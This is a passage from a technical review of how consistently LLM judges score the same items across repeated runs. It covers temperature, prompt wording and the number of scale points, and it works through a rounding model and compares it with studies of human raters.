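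Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant effect on alpha, so the low values do not come from using only three runs.

The variation can disappear when the task is easier. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo judge 100 answers as true or false, five times each at temperature 0. The answers were written by the small model Mistral 7B for questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Each answer got the same verdict all five times, although the explanations often cited different facts. Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad (2025) published a later version of the work as *CLEV*.

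We can infer little about judging in general from this result, because the prompt contained the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which other comic book the writer of *Crossed* wrote, the proposed answer is *The Boys*, and the reference answer is *Preacher*. The judge only has to compare two titles. When Badshah and Sajjad removed the reference answers, the same judge's macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives both verdicts equal weight) fell from 0.951 to 0.478 on Mistral's HotpotQA answers. With the reference in the prompt, most items probably resemble the clear 5 in the first section.

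The standard prompt in *DAFE* also has the model give its decision before its explanation, so a change in the explanation cannot alter the verdict. And 100 answers are a small sample, because if 3% of such answers changed their verdict within five trials, a test of 100 would still show no changes about one time in twenty.

Two labels do not guarantee stability either. SummaC also has two labels, and its judges must search a whole article for a contradiction. Even on HotpotQA, Badshah and Sajjad found that 13% of verdicts changed between repeated evaluations when they told the judge to return only "True" or "False" without an explanation. Agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does, fell from 0.95 to 0.72. The paper does not explain why so many verdicts changed, which is surprising for one-word answers at temperature 0, but the result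 shows that the earlier perfect score depended on the prompt as well as the task.

### Stable averages and unstable items

A judge's overall results can stay almost the same from run to run even when many of its individual scores change. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had four open-weight models review 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for conferences on language technology. Each model reviewed every paper three times with each of five prompts, at a temperature of 1, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The mean absolute error relative to human reviewers' scores and the correlation with those scores both had a standard deviation of only about 0.02 between runs.

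However, averaged over the twenty combinations of model and prompt, 40.5% of individual papers did not get the same score in all three runs. For 22.1%, the highest and lowest scores were more than half a point apart.

Both findings can hold because random changes in opposite directions cancel out when scores are averaged. Suppose each paper's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other papers. The average over 984 papers then has a standard deviation of only 0.5 / √984, or about 0.016. An average over a large dataset will therefore look stable even if the judge's individual scores vary widely between runs.

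In a control experiment from the same study, Hatzel and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B review every unedited paper ten times and compared the final score with the initial one. The score was lower for 28.2% of papers, higher for 27.1% and unchanged for the rest. Although more than half of the scores changed, the average hardly moved because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out.

The control was part of an experiment on whether authors can raise their scores by letting a model revise the paper after each review. When the model could make only superficial edits, 36% of scores rose over ten rounds and 22% fell. Some scores also rose in the control, where nothing was edited. The comparison suggests that editing increased the share of scores that rose by about 9 percentage points and reduced the share that fell by about 6.

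How much this variation matters depends on how the scores are used. A researcher comparing two chatbots on a thousand answers can often tolerate unstable individual scores. But Lau points out that companies also use scores to route customers' queries and decide which complaints need attention. In those cases, the outcome for a customer may depend on a single score.

### Which criteria vary most

Lau's study of a company chatbot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as judges. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. The judges gave separate scores between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, and wrote their reasoning before each score. Completeness had the largest standard deviations across runs. Relevance had the lowest average for most combinations of model and temperature.

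Lau describes the inconsistency as substantial, but it was uneven. The mean standard deviations were low, with many outliers. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers an accuracy score of 1 on nearly every run, but a few answers switched between 0 and 1. If ten runs split evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.53, the highest possible on this scale. A company that checks only the average standard deviation may miss the answers whose scores switch.

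The prompt may explain part of the trouble with completeness. It defines the criterion as whether the answer provides "a complete response to the question", but doesn't describe what the scores between 0 and 1 mean. It also instructs the judge to give zero on every criterion if the answer says that it cannot find any information, or something similar. One of the chatbot's answers explained why it could not supply a diagram the user had requested. Gemini gave the answer 1 for completeness because it fully explained the limitation, while GPT-4o gave it 0.5 because it suggested no alternatives. A score of 0 would also be defensible under the rule about missing information. Here two models disagreed, but the same ambiguity could lead a single judge to reason differently and give different scores on different runs.

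Fluency was the least stable criterion in *Rating Roulette*. The DeepSeek model and Qwen3 had high alphas for the coherence and factual consistency of the summaries but very low alphas for fluency, which the prompt defined by grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. The low alphas could mean that the judges often changed their fluency scores from run to run, or only that they gave nearly all the summaries similar scores.

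An LLM judge can vary on different criteria from those on which people disagree. Expert human raters of the same summaries agreed more on fluency (alpha = 0.588) than on relevance (alpha = 0.398).

### Whether stronger models vary less

In *Rating Roulette*, the newest model, Qwen3, was the most consistent on both SummaC and MT-Bench. Its ability at the task explains this better than its size does. On SummaC, Qwen3 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) of 79.4%. Llama had 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A judge that can barely tell the two kinds of summary apart will often put substantial probability on both labels, and sampling then picks one or the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute such gains to models being newer and larger, but size cannot be the reason here, since Qwen3 has 32 billion parameters and Llama has 70 billion.

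*Review Arcade* suggests the opposite. The table shows the share of papers for which at least one score differed across three runs, by model and prompt.

| Prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 17.3% | 17.8% | 84.7% | 74.0% |
| Default, with acceptance rate | 35.8% | 21.2% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Written by a language model | 18.4% | 10.5% | 60.8% | 48.1% |
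| With ACL reviewing guidelines | 22.3% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| The same, as a strict senior reviewer | 27.2% | 27.2% | 51.5% | 16.9% |
| Average | 24.2% | 17.1% | 69.3% | 51.4% |

The two reasoning models, Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS, varied far more than the other two, and the review format is a likely reason. All five prompts required a JSON object with the scores before the strengths and weaknesses, so a model without hidden reasoning has to output its score before it has written any assessment of the paper. A reasoning model first generates a long chain of thought, which can differ on every run.

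The low rates for Llama and Gemma don't necessarily mean that they judged the papers more reliably. Llama's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.88 points for accepted papers and 1.52 points for rejected papers. A model that scores nearly every paper generously would produce this pattern, and its scores would rarely change. This could also explain why Llama looks so stable in *Review Arcade* and so unstable in *Rating Roulette*, which uses alpha to compare the changes with the differences among items. The two studies also used different versions of Llama and different tasks.

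The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. GPT-OSS changed its score between runs for 74.0% of papers with the minimal prompt, but for 16.9% when told to act as a strict senior reviewer. The strict prompt may have made its judgements more consistent, or it may simply have pushed most papers towards the same low score. Llama's scores varied most with the strict prompt, so the prompt doesn't reduce variation in every model.

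The size of the changes also depended on the prompt. With the default prompt, which allowed half-points, Qwen3.6 changed its score for 79.1% of papers, but by more than half a point for only 20.1%. With the prompt written by a language model, which required whole numbers, it changed its score for 60.8% of papers, and every change was at least a full point. The prompts also differ in length and content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scale. It does show that a coarser scale can look more consistent when measured by how often scores change, and less consistent when measured by how much they change.

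Several studies of commercial models found much higher agreement between runs. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four judges each rated conversations five times for how safely chatbots handle suicide risk. Alpha across runs was 0.98 for GPT-4o, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.93 for GPT-5.2 and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 was slightly less consistent than GPT-4o, and their confidence intervals do not overlap, so a newer model from the same company is not always a more consistent judge.

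Grading in medical education gives a similar result. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* reports how well models and people agreed with their own earlier marks, using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.93, and the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 both reached 0.85. Of the three human graders, one reached 0.98 and the other two were between 0.85 and 0.90. By this measure, the better models repeat their marks about as well as people do. Most studies of LLM judges lack this comparison because their benchmarks rarely record whether a human rater gives the same score twice.

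Models agree less with one another than each does with itself across runs. The four judges of the suicide-risk conversations had an alpha of only 0.78 with one another. The gap was wider in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested judges on AI-generated responses in global health. Over three runs, the average kappa was 0.90 within a model and 0.53 between models. Getting the same score from repeated runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that another capable model would agree.

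A more detailed prompt may make scores more consistent on questions that need specialist knowledge. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six models score what aspiring school principals wrote and said about hiring teachers. The models ranged from Amazon's Nova Lite to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One prompt gave only the rubric's definitions and instructions, another added scored examples, and a third also explained step by step why each example deserved its score. Scores varied less with the more detailed prompts and with models that did better on language benchmarks.

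Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such benefit when they added ten examples to the SummaC prompt, asked the judge to think step by step, or did both. Alpha fell by less than 0.02 in every case. The studies may differ because examples help more with a school leadership rubric, whose terms a model might otherwise interpret in several ways, than with the everyday question of whether a summary contradicts an article.

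Little of this evidence concerns the latest models. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6-35B are among the newest judges that these studies ran repeatedly. Hatzel and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, but only once per prompt, so their data don't show whether a stronger commercial model would have been more consistent on the same papers.

### What a lower temperature achieves

Lowering the temperature usually makes scores more repeatable, but the gain differs greatly between models. In *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, GPT-3.5 labelled the same texts twice at each temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raised the average agreement between the two passes from 91.7% to 97.6%. With examples in the prompt, the same change raised agreement from 92.3% to 95.4%.

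*The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective* tested three models on a more subjective task. The models rated how far the meaning of a Chinese compound word follows from the meanings of its parts, with separate ratings for the first part, the second part and the whole word. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each model's ratings.

| Model | Temperature | First part | Second part | Whole word |
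|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 0.369 | 0.321 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4 | 0.2 | 0.771 | 0.703 | 0.820 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 0.178 | 0.157 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
| Qwen-plus | 1.0 | 0.712 | 0.792 | 0.696 |
| Qwen-plus | 0.2 | 0.811 | 0.846 | 0.765 |

The same temperature produces different amounts of randomness in different models, because models differ in how far apart the logits of their most likely scores are. At a temperature of 1, single ratings from DeepSeek-V3 were nearly useless for ranking individual words, while Qwen-plus was about as consistent as the other two models were at 0.2.

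Lowering the temperature to 0 had mixed effects in Lau's study. Gemini's standard deviations dropped to zero or nearly zero, and those of the two GPT models fell clearly. The two Claude models improved little, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. With ten runs per question, this small increase may be chance, but the lack of a clear improvement still matters to anyone who relies on temperature 0 for consistent scores.

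Lau suggests that the models differ in their architecture or in how they pick tokens, but tests neither explanation. Switching between the two temperatures changed how much the scores scattered but hardly changed their averages.

Turning sampling off lowered judges' accuracy only slightly in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests on SummaC. Balanced accuracy fell from an average of 59.1% for single sampled runs to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen3. None of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs, which was 2.06, 0.50 and 0.32 points respectively. The figures therefore give little support to their conclusion that gaining consistency reduces performance. In the study of Chinese compounds, ratings at the lower temperature generally matched human ratings more closely, with some exceptions for Qwen-plus.

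In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) also found that temperature had almost no effect on accuracy. Their judges gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 to the steps that AI agents planned when using software tools, and a program supplied the correct scores. In the two pairings of judge and agent they tested, changing the judge's temperature moved its average agreement with the program by at most 0.25 percentage points. Like the stable figures in *Review Arcade*, this is an average over many items, so it would be much the same whether the individual scores stayed the same or changed on every run.

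## Why a coarser scale changes its score less often

In the peer-review study by Hatzel and colleagues, Qwen3.6 changed its score more often when the prompt allowed half-points than when it required whole numbers, but by smaller amounts. Rounding can produce this pattern even if the number of points on the scale doesn't affect how the judge assesses an item.

### The rounding model

Suppose that each run of the judge produces a hidden judgement on a line from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each item has a fixed position on the line, and the judgement is that position plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The items are spread evenly along the line. A scale with k points divides the line into k equal bins, and the score is the number of the bin that contains the judgement. A judgement beyond either end of the line goes into the nearest bin.

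This model is only an illustration. The value of 0.05 is arbitrary, and a language model computes a probability for each score token. These probabilities need not come from dividing one continuous judgement into intervals.

A score changes between two runs only if a bin boundary falls between the two hidden judgements. The table shows two pairs of runs, and the hidden judgements in each pair are 0.06 apart.

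| Hidden judgements | Three points | Five points | Ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 and 0.64 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 0.65 and 0.71 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 7 and 8 |

The three-point scale gives both items in the first pair the same score and exaggerates the difference in the second pair, because the step from 2 to 3 covers half of the normalised range. On the ten-point scale, the scores within each pair differ by only a ninth of the range.

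To find how often scores flip in general, start with the distance between two runs of the same item. The difference between their hidden judgements has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05 = 0.071, and its average size is

2 × 0.05 / √π = 0.056

With items spread evenly over a line of length 1, the chance that any particular boundary falls inside this gap is also 0.056. A scale with k points has k − 1 boundaries, so the average number of boundaries between two runs is

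(k − 1) × 0.056

This gives 0.113 for three points, 0.226 for five and 0.508 for ten. On the three- and five-point scales, two runs almost never straddle more than one boundary, so the first two figures are also the flip rates. On the ten-point scale, about 4% of pairs of runs straddle two boundaries but count as one flip, so the flip rate is 0.47.

The variance between runs is half the average squared difference between two scores. On the three-point scale nearly every flip is one point, so the average squared difference is about 0.113. Half of that is a variance of 0.056, and the standard deviation is 0.24. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.34 for five points and, once the two-point flips are included, 0.54 for ten. Dividing each standard deviation by k − 1 gives the standard deviation of the normalised scores.

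The intraclass correlation also depends on the total variance of the scores. If a judge uses all k levels equally often, the total variance is (k² − 1) / 12, which is 0.67 for three levels, 2 for five and 8.25 for ten. The intraclass correlation for the three-point scale is therefore 1 − 0.056 / 0.67 = 0.92.

| Measure | Three points | Five points | Ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 11% | 23% | 47% |
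| Standard deviation, scale points | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation, normalised | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mean absolute difference, normalised | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The coarse scale has higher exact agreement and a smaller spread in scale points, but a larger normalised spread and lower reliability. The hidden judgement is equally noisy in all three columns, so none of these differences reflects the quality of the judge.

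The mean absolute difference stays the same because a coarser scale has fewer boundaries, but crossing one moves the score proportionally further. A scale with k points has k − 1 boundaries, and each crossing moves the normalised score by 1 / (k − 1). The standard deviation changes because it squares the differences, which gives more weight to a few large jumps than to many small ones. The standard deviation also depends somewhat on the method of averaging. The table uses the square root of the average variance. Averaging the items' standard deviations instead gives 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06, which is the same order with smaller gaps.

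The intraclass correlation rises with the number of scale points because rounding adds error, and a finer scale adds less of it. On a three-point scale, two items judged at 0.35 and 0.65 get the same score, while two runs that judge the same item at 0.65 and 0.71 give it different scores. As the number of points grows, the intraclass correlation approaches 0.97, its value for the unrounded judgements.

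### Items that cluster near a boundary

Real items are rarely spread evenly across the scale. A batch of news sentences may be mostly neutral, and a strong chatbot's answers mostly good. The flip rate then depends on where the boundaries between scores lie as well as how many there are. The table gives the rounding model's flip rates when every item sits at the same position.

| Points | Items spread evenly | All items at 0.50 | All items at 0.33 |
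|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 17% |
| 10 | 47% | 54% | 50% |

For neutral items, a two-point scale is far less consistent than a five-point one, because its only boundary is at the midpoint, where those items fall. Scores on a three-point scale almost never change between runs for neutral items, but they change half the time for items a third of the way up the range, where its lower boundary lies. Using fewer points can therefore reduce consistency even as measured by exact agreement, the measure that most favours coarse scales.

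Items at the end of the scale have the opposite effect. An item at 1.0 flips on 4% of pairs with ten points and almost never with three or five. Such items are common in practice. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 answers from six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5, and 78.9% of them got a 5. On such data, the choice between five and ten points may hardly affect the flip rate, even if it would on harder items.

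### Judges that use only a few of the points

Another of the model's assumptions, that a judge offered ten points will use all ten, is false for many judges. In an early example, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries from 1 to 100. The scores fell mostly between 70 and 100, with 90 and 95 far more common than neighbours such as 92, and the models almost never gave a score from 1 to 60.

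On shorter scales, more recent models also concentrate their scores on a few values. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-points. It gave each of the 15 essays in one comparison either 3.5 or 7.5, although it justified the marks with coherent legal analysis. In a larger set of 150 marks, the only other values were a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s.

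In the rounding model, how often a score changes depends on how many of the scale's values the judge uses. If a judge used every value on a hundred-point scale, more than 90% of its pairs of runs would disagree. If it gave only multiples of ten, about half would. A judge that gives only 1 or 8 on a nine-point scale has a single boundary, and if that boundary lies in the middle of evenly spread items, only 6% of pairs disagree. This flip rate is a quarter of that of a judge that uses every point on a five-point scale. But each flip covers seven of the nine-point scale's eight steps, and the judge's normalised standard deviation is 0.15, against 0.08 for the five-point judge.

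A judge may also avoid one end of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five automatic judges with human raters on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Individual human raters placed 25.4% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while no judge placed more than 9.3% of its scores there on any of the six traits. Because almost all the judges' scores fell in the bottom three levels, switching to a three-point scale would reduce score changes by less than the rounding model predicts.

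Favourite numbers can also shift the scores systematically, because the model keeps using them when the range changes. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score answers on a deliberately odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of the answers. It usually gave top marks on the scale from 0 to 5, but 7.0 on the odd scale normalises to only 0.8. As a result, 81.5% of the normalised scores differed by more than a tenth of the range from those on a scale from 0 to 100. On an equally odd scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the figure was 12.1%. The judge often gave 2.0 there, which is close to the top.

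Adding an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the problem. For the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of large differences from the 0 to 5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended chatbot prompts. These effects don't depend on the number of points, so anyone who changes both the range and the number of points in one experiment can mistake one effect for the other.

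### Noise that grows with the number of points

The most important assumption is that the hidden judgement is equally noisy on every scale. If a longer scale makes the judgement itself noisier, it can lose its advantage in reliability. A moderate increase is enough in the rounding model. If switching from five to ten points raised the noise by a third, from 0.05 to 0.067, the intraclass correlation for ten points would fall from 0.96 to 0.94, the same as for five.

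In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) studied this question for human questionnaires with a very similar model. Each simulated person has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Evenly spaced thresholds between −2 and 2 convert that score plus noise into an answer. When the amount of noise did not depend on the number of points on the scale, the correlation between answers and true scores rose steeply up to about four to six points, then levelled off and did not fall even at 100 points.

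They then let the noise grow with the number of points, arguing that someone who can tell a 1 from a 2 on a five-point scale may not be able to do so on a scale of 20 or 100. With this change, there was a best number of points, which depended on how fast the noise grew. In the mildest condition, the noise rose from 0.05 on a 2-point scale to 0.5 on a 20-point scale, and seven points worked best. With twice as much noise throughout, five points worked best, and with four times as much, four points did.

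These simulations show that the best number of points depends on how much noise grows as the scale gets longer, which researchers have to measure for each kind of rater and task.

### What studies of human raters found

Psychologists have argued about the best number of points for a rating scale since 1924, when Symonds proposed seven. In 1939 Champney and Marshall reported that adding points improved reliability up to about 22 points. Matell and Jacoby concluded in 1971 that the number of points did not affect reliability or validity, and Chang found in 1994 that a four-point scale was more reliable than a six-point one.

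Preston and Colman (2000) ran one of the most thorough experiments, reported in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. They asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. The table shows the correlation between the two occasions next to the intraclass correlation from the rounding model. The model's noise level was not fitted to these data, so the two correlations can be compared only in how they change with the number of points.

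| Points | Human ratings, test and retest | Rounding model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Both columns are higher at seven points than at two or three, and both are flat between seven and ten. The human ratings are less reliable at 101 points, which growing noise can explain but rounding cannot. The evidence for this drop is weak, however, because reliability at 101 points differed significantly only from reliability at eight and nine points. People also wrote down a number on the 101-point scale instead of circling one from a printed row, which could have made their answers less consistent.

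Preston and Colman generally recommend seven, nine or ten points, but five or even three for people who are short of time. Their respondents rated the shortest scales as the quickest to use and the worst for expressing their feelings. Neither consideration applies to a language model, and neither does the traditional argument for seven points, which rests on the limits of human short-term memory. But very coarse scales lose information because they have so few possible scores, and that should affect any rater.

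Some experiments find that the number of scale points has almost no effect because they measure averages. In *GENIE*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers on three different days to judge a language model's answers to 360 questions, using either two labels or five. The number of labels had little effect on how much the model's overall score varied between days. We would expect this from rounding. In the rounding model above, single answers flip four times as often with five labels as with two, but these changes largely cancel in an average of 360.

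### Explanations that go beyond rounding

People who recommend coarse scales for LLM judges usually expect fewer levels to make the judge's assessments steadier, beyond the effect of rounding. They commonly give two reasons, and each implies different results from rounding alone.

One reason is that fewer levels are easier to define. A prompt can describe three levels of toxicity in three clear sentences, but few people could say what separates a 6 from a 7 on a ten-point scale. Without a definition, the judge can interpret the difference differently on each run. The other reason is familiarity. Five-star reviews and five-point questionnaires are common in the text that models learn from, so a model may have learned a much clearer meaning for 4 out of 5 than for 5 out of 8.

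| Explanation | Normalised spread between runs | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding alone | Falls as points are added | Merging scores after the run works as well as a coarser prompt |
| Clearer definitions | Can rise as points are added | Describing every level of the long scale removes the rise |
| Familiarity | Lowest on common scales, whatever their length | Descriptions help little, and six points do worse than five |

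The prediction about merging is easy to test. A ten-point prompt is run several times, and its scores are merged, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, then compared with repeated scores from a five-point prompt. If rounding alone explains the difference in consistency, the merged scores will change between runs exactly as often as the five-point scores, because the remaining boundaries are in the same places. If the five-point scores change less often, the shorter scale has also made the model's underlying judgement more consistent.

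Jo and colleagues compared scales that allow any decimal with scales of the same range that allow only whole numbers, which gives a rough idea of how much rounding explains. If judges simply rounded to the nearest whole number and the texts were spread evenly, the normalised scores would move by 0.125 on average on a three-point scale and by 0.0125 on a 21-point scale. The observed shifts were 0.146 and 0.078, so rounding could account for most of the shift on the short scale but little of it on the long one. The rest must come from run-to-run variability, uneven use of the numbers or a real change in the judgement.

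Jo and colleagues also tested whether vague criteria cause the differences between scales. They reasoned that, if so, giving the models a rubric that split each concept into several dimensions should make scores depend less on the scale. The rubric made almost no difference, changing their measures of sensitivity by less than 0.01. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation from definitions, because the rubric clarified what toxicity is but didn't describe each score, and the study measured shifts between scales rather than variation between runs.

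Detailed instructions had a similarly limited effect in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They made judges of chatbot conversations more stable under typing errors and synonyms, but hardly improved the reliability of the scores. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale improved reliability, but moving to seven points brought no consistent further gain, a pattern that rounding would produce.

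Adding descriptions to a scale can also change the scores. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) found that a model's scores on a five-point and a ten-point numerical scale agreed more closely than its scores on five plain numbers and on five levels with short descriptions such as "Strongly Agree". An experiment that shortens the scale and adds descriptions at the same time therefore does not show which change made the difference.

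The evidence for familiarity is suggestive at best. Licht and colleagues note that in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with roughly one million for 24 or 26 percent. These counts could explain why models favour round numbers, but they don't show that models understand five-point scales better than others.

One result on agreement between models and people is harder to explain by rounding. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a short range did not force anyone to round more coarsely. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Rounding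 would lead to better agreement on the longer scales if the raters used only whole numbers, and would make no difference between scales if they used fractions freely. Familiarity could explain why the shortest scale did best, but not why 0 to 10 did worst, because that range is also very common.

*PersistBench* (2026) also contradicts the idea that rounding is the only cause. Three models scored 30 samples on scales of five to ten points. Exact agreement between them fell from 40% with five points to 13% with ten, as rounding predicts. Rounding alone should also have lowered the normalised variance between the models, but it rose from 0.073, the lowest for any scale, to 0.088. Normalised variance was higher with six points than with five, seven or ten, which fits the familiarity explanation. However, 13% of 30 samples is only four, and the figures measure disagreement between different models,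 which may interpret a long scale differently even if each is steady from run to run.

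## What experiments find when the number of points changes

The usual argument for a coarse scale is that its scores are more consistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, attributes the limited reproducibility of rating scales to their subjectivity and presents yes-or-no checks as a remedy. Few researchers have tested the argument directly by scoring the same items many times on both a short scale and a long one. Most score each item once per scale, compare different models, or compare a model with people, so their results mix the effect of the scale with other differences.

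### Repeated runs with two, five and ten points

In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne gave five models questions with responses and asked them to score each response for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality or conciseness. They used 1,000 responses for each criterion. Every model scored every response five times at a temperature of 1 on each of four scales: the numbers 1 to 5, the numbers 1 to 10, five phrases from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and "No" or "Yes". The prompt asked for the score alone, so differing explanations could not have caused the variation.

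Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was generally lower for phrase and yes-or-no answers than for numeric ones. The exception was Mistral-7B, which was highly consistent on every scale. Longer definitions of the criterion tended to raise alpha. A smaller test on some of the harmlessness responses gives exact figures for two models.

| Model | Temperature | No or yes | Five phrases | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
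|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.4 | 0.777 | 0.582 | 0.841 | 0.954 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.7 | 0.669 | 0.351 | 0.710 | 0.905 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.0 | 0.532 | 0.366 | 0.683 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.835 | 0.954 | 0.961 |

The ten-point scale has the highest alpha in every row, contrary to what the usual advice implies. But GPT-4 Turbo's alphas are close to what rounding alone would produce. For a judge that is equally steady on all three scales, the rounding model gives 0.89 for two points, 0.94 for five and 0.96 for ten. The low alpha for yes-or-no answers is therefore weak evidence that this format made GPT-4 Turbo's judgement less stable.

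A judge can even change its answer least often on the scale with the lowest alpha. With two labels, alpha puts an upper limit on the flip rate, as with SummaC. GPT-4 Turbo's alpha of 0.881 means that two runs gave different answers for at most 6% of the responses. For Llama-2 at a temperature of 1, the limit is 23%. Alpha sets no useful limit for the longer scales, where a low value can come from many small changes or a few large ones. Yes or no might still suit someone who needs the same label every time, though ten points would be better for telling the responses apart.

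Llama-2 was less consistent on short scales than rounding alone can explain. If the rounding model has enough noise to match Llama-2's ten-point alpha at a temperature of 1, it predicts alphas of about 0.78 for five points and 0.67 for two, but the actual values were 0.683 and 0.532. Either the short scales made Llama-2's judgements noisier or Llama-2 used their levels very unevenly. At a temperature of 0.1, however, its yes-or-no answers were about as consistent as its scores from 1 to 5, so even the ranking of the scales depends on the temperature.

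The five phrases had a lower alpha than the numbers 1 to 5 in every row. Both scales have five levels, so the number of points can't be the reason. The difference may come from the wording of the levels or from the way alpha is calculated. Lee, Hong and Thorne classify the phrases as ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Ordinal alpha sets the distance between two levels by how often the judge uses them and the levels in between, so it can differ from alpha for numbers even if the judge makes the same choices. This doesn't affect the yes-or-no results, because every version of alpha gives the same value when there are only two labels.

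All five models in the main test date from 2023, and four have only 7 billion parameters, so the advantage of the numerical scales may not hold for current judges.

### Yes-or-no checks with newer judges

In tests, newer models have answered yes-or-no questions far more consistently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with code, used Claude Opus 4.5 to check the same 30 answers against a rubric five times. Of 510 judgements, 99.2% were the same in all five runs. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged five times whether proposed code changes met each of 200 criteria. Its verdict changed at least once for 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B. This gap suggests that the wording of a criterion affects how consistently a judge applies it, although with 100 criteria from each model, the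 gap is just within what chance could produce.

Neither study tested a longer scale, so the stability may not come from using only two labels. Both papers attribute it to rubrics made of narrow, self-contained criteria, such as whether an answer names the function that causes an error. Most answers clearly do or clearly don't, so few are borderline. Helpfulness, which Lee, Hong and Thorne's judges also had to reduce to yes or no, is a matter of degree, so many responses will fall near the judge's cutoff. The newer judges are also much stronger models, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the scale.

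Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on four tasks, two of which are relevant here. In one, the judge labels a statement as factually correct or incorrect. In the other, it rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Each judge evaluated every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction, so the design measures agreement both between runs and between prompts.

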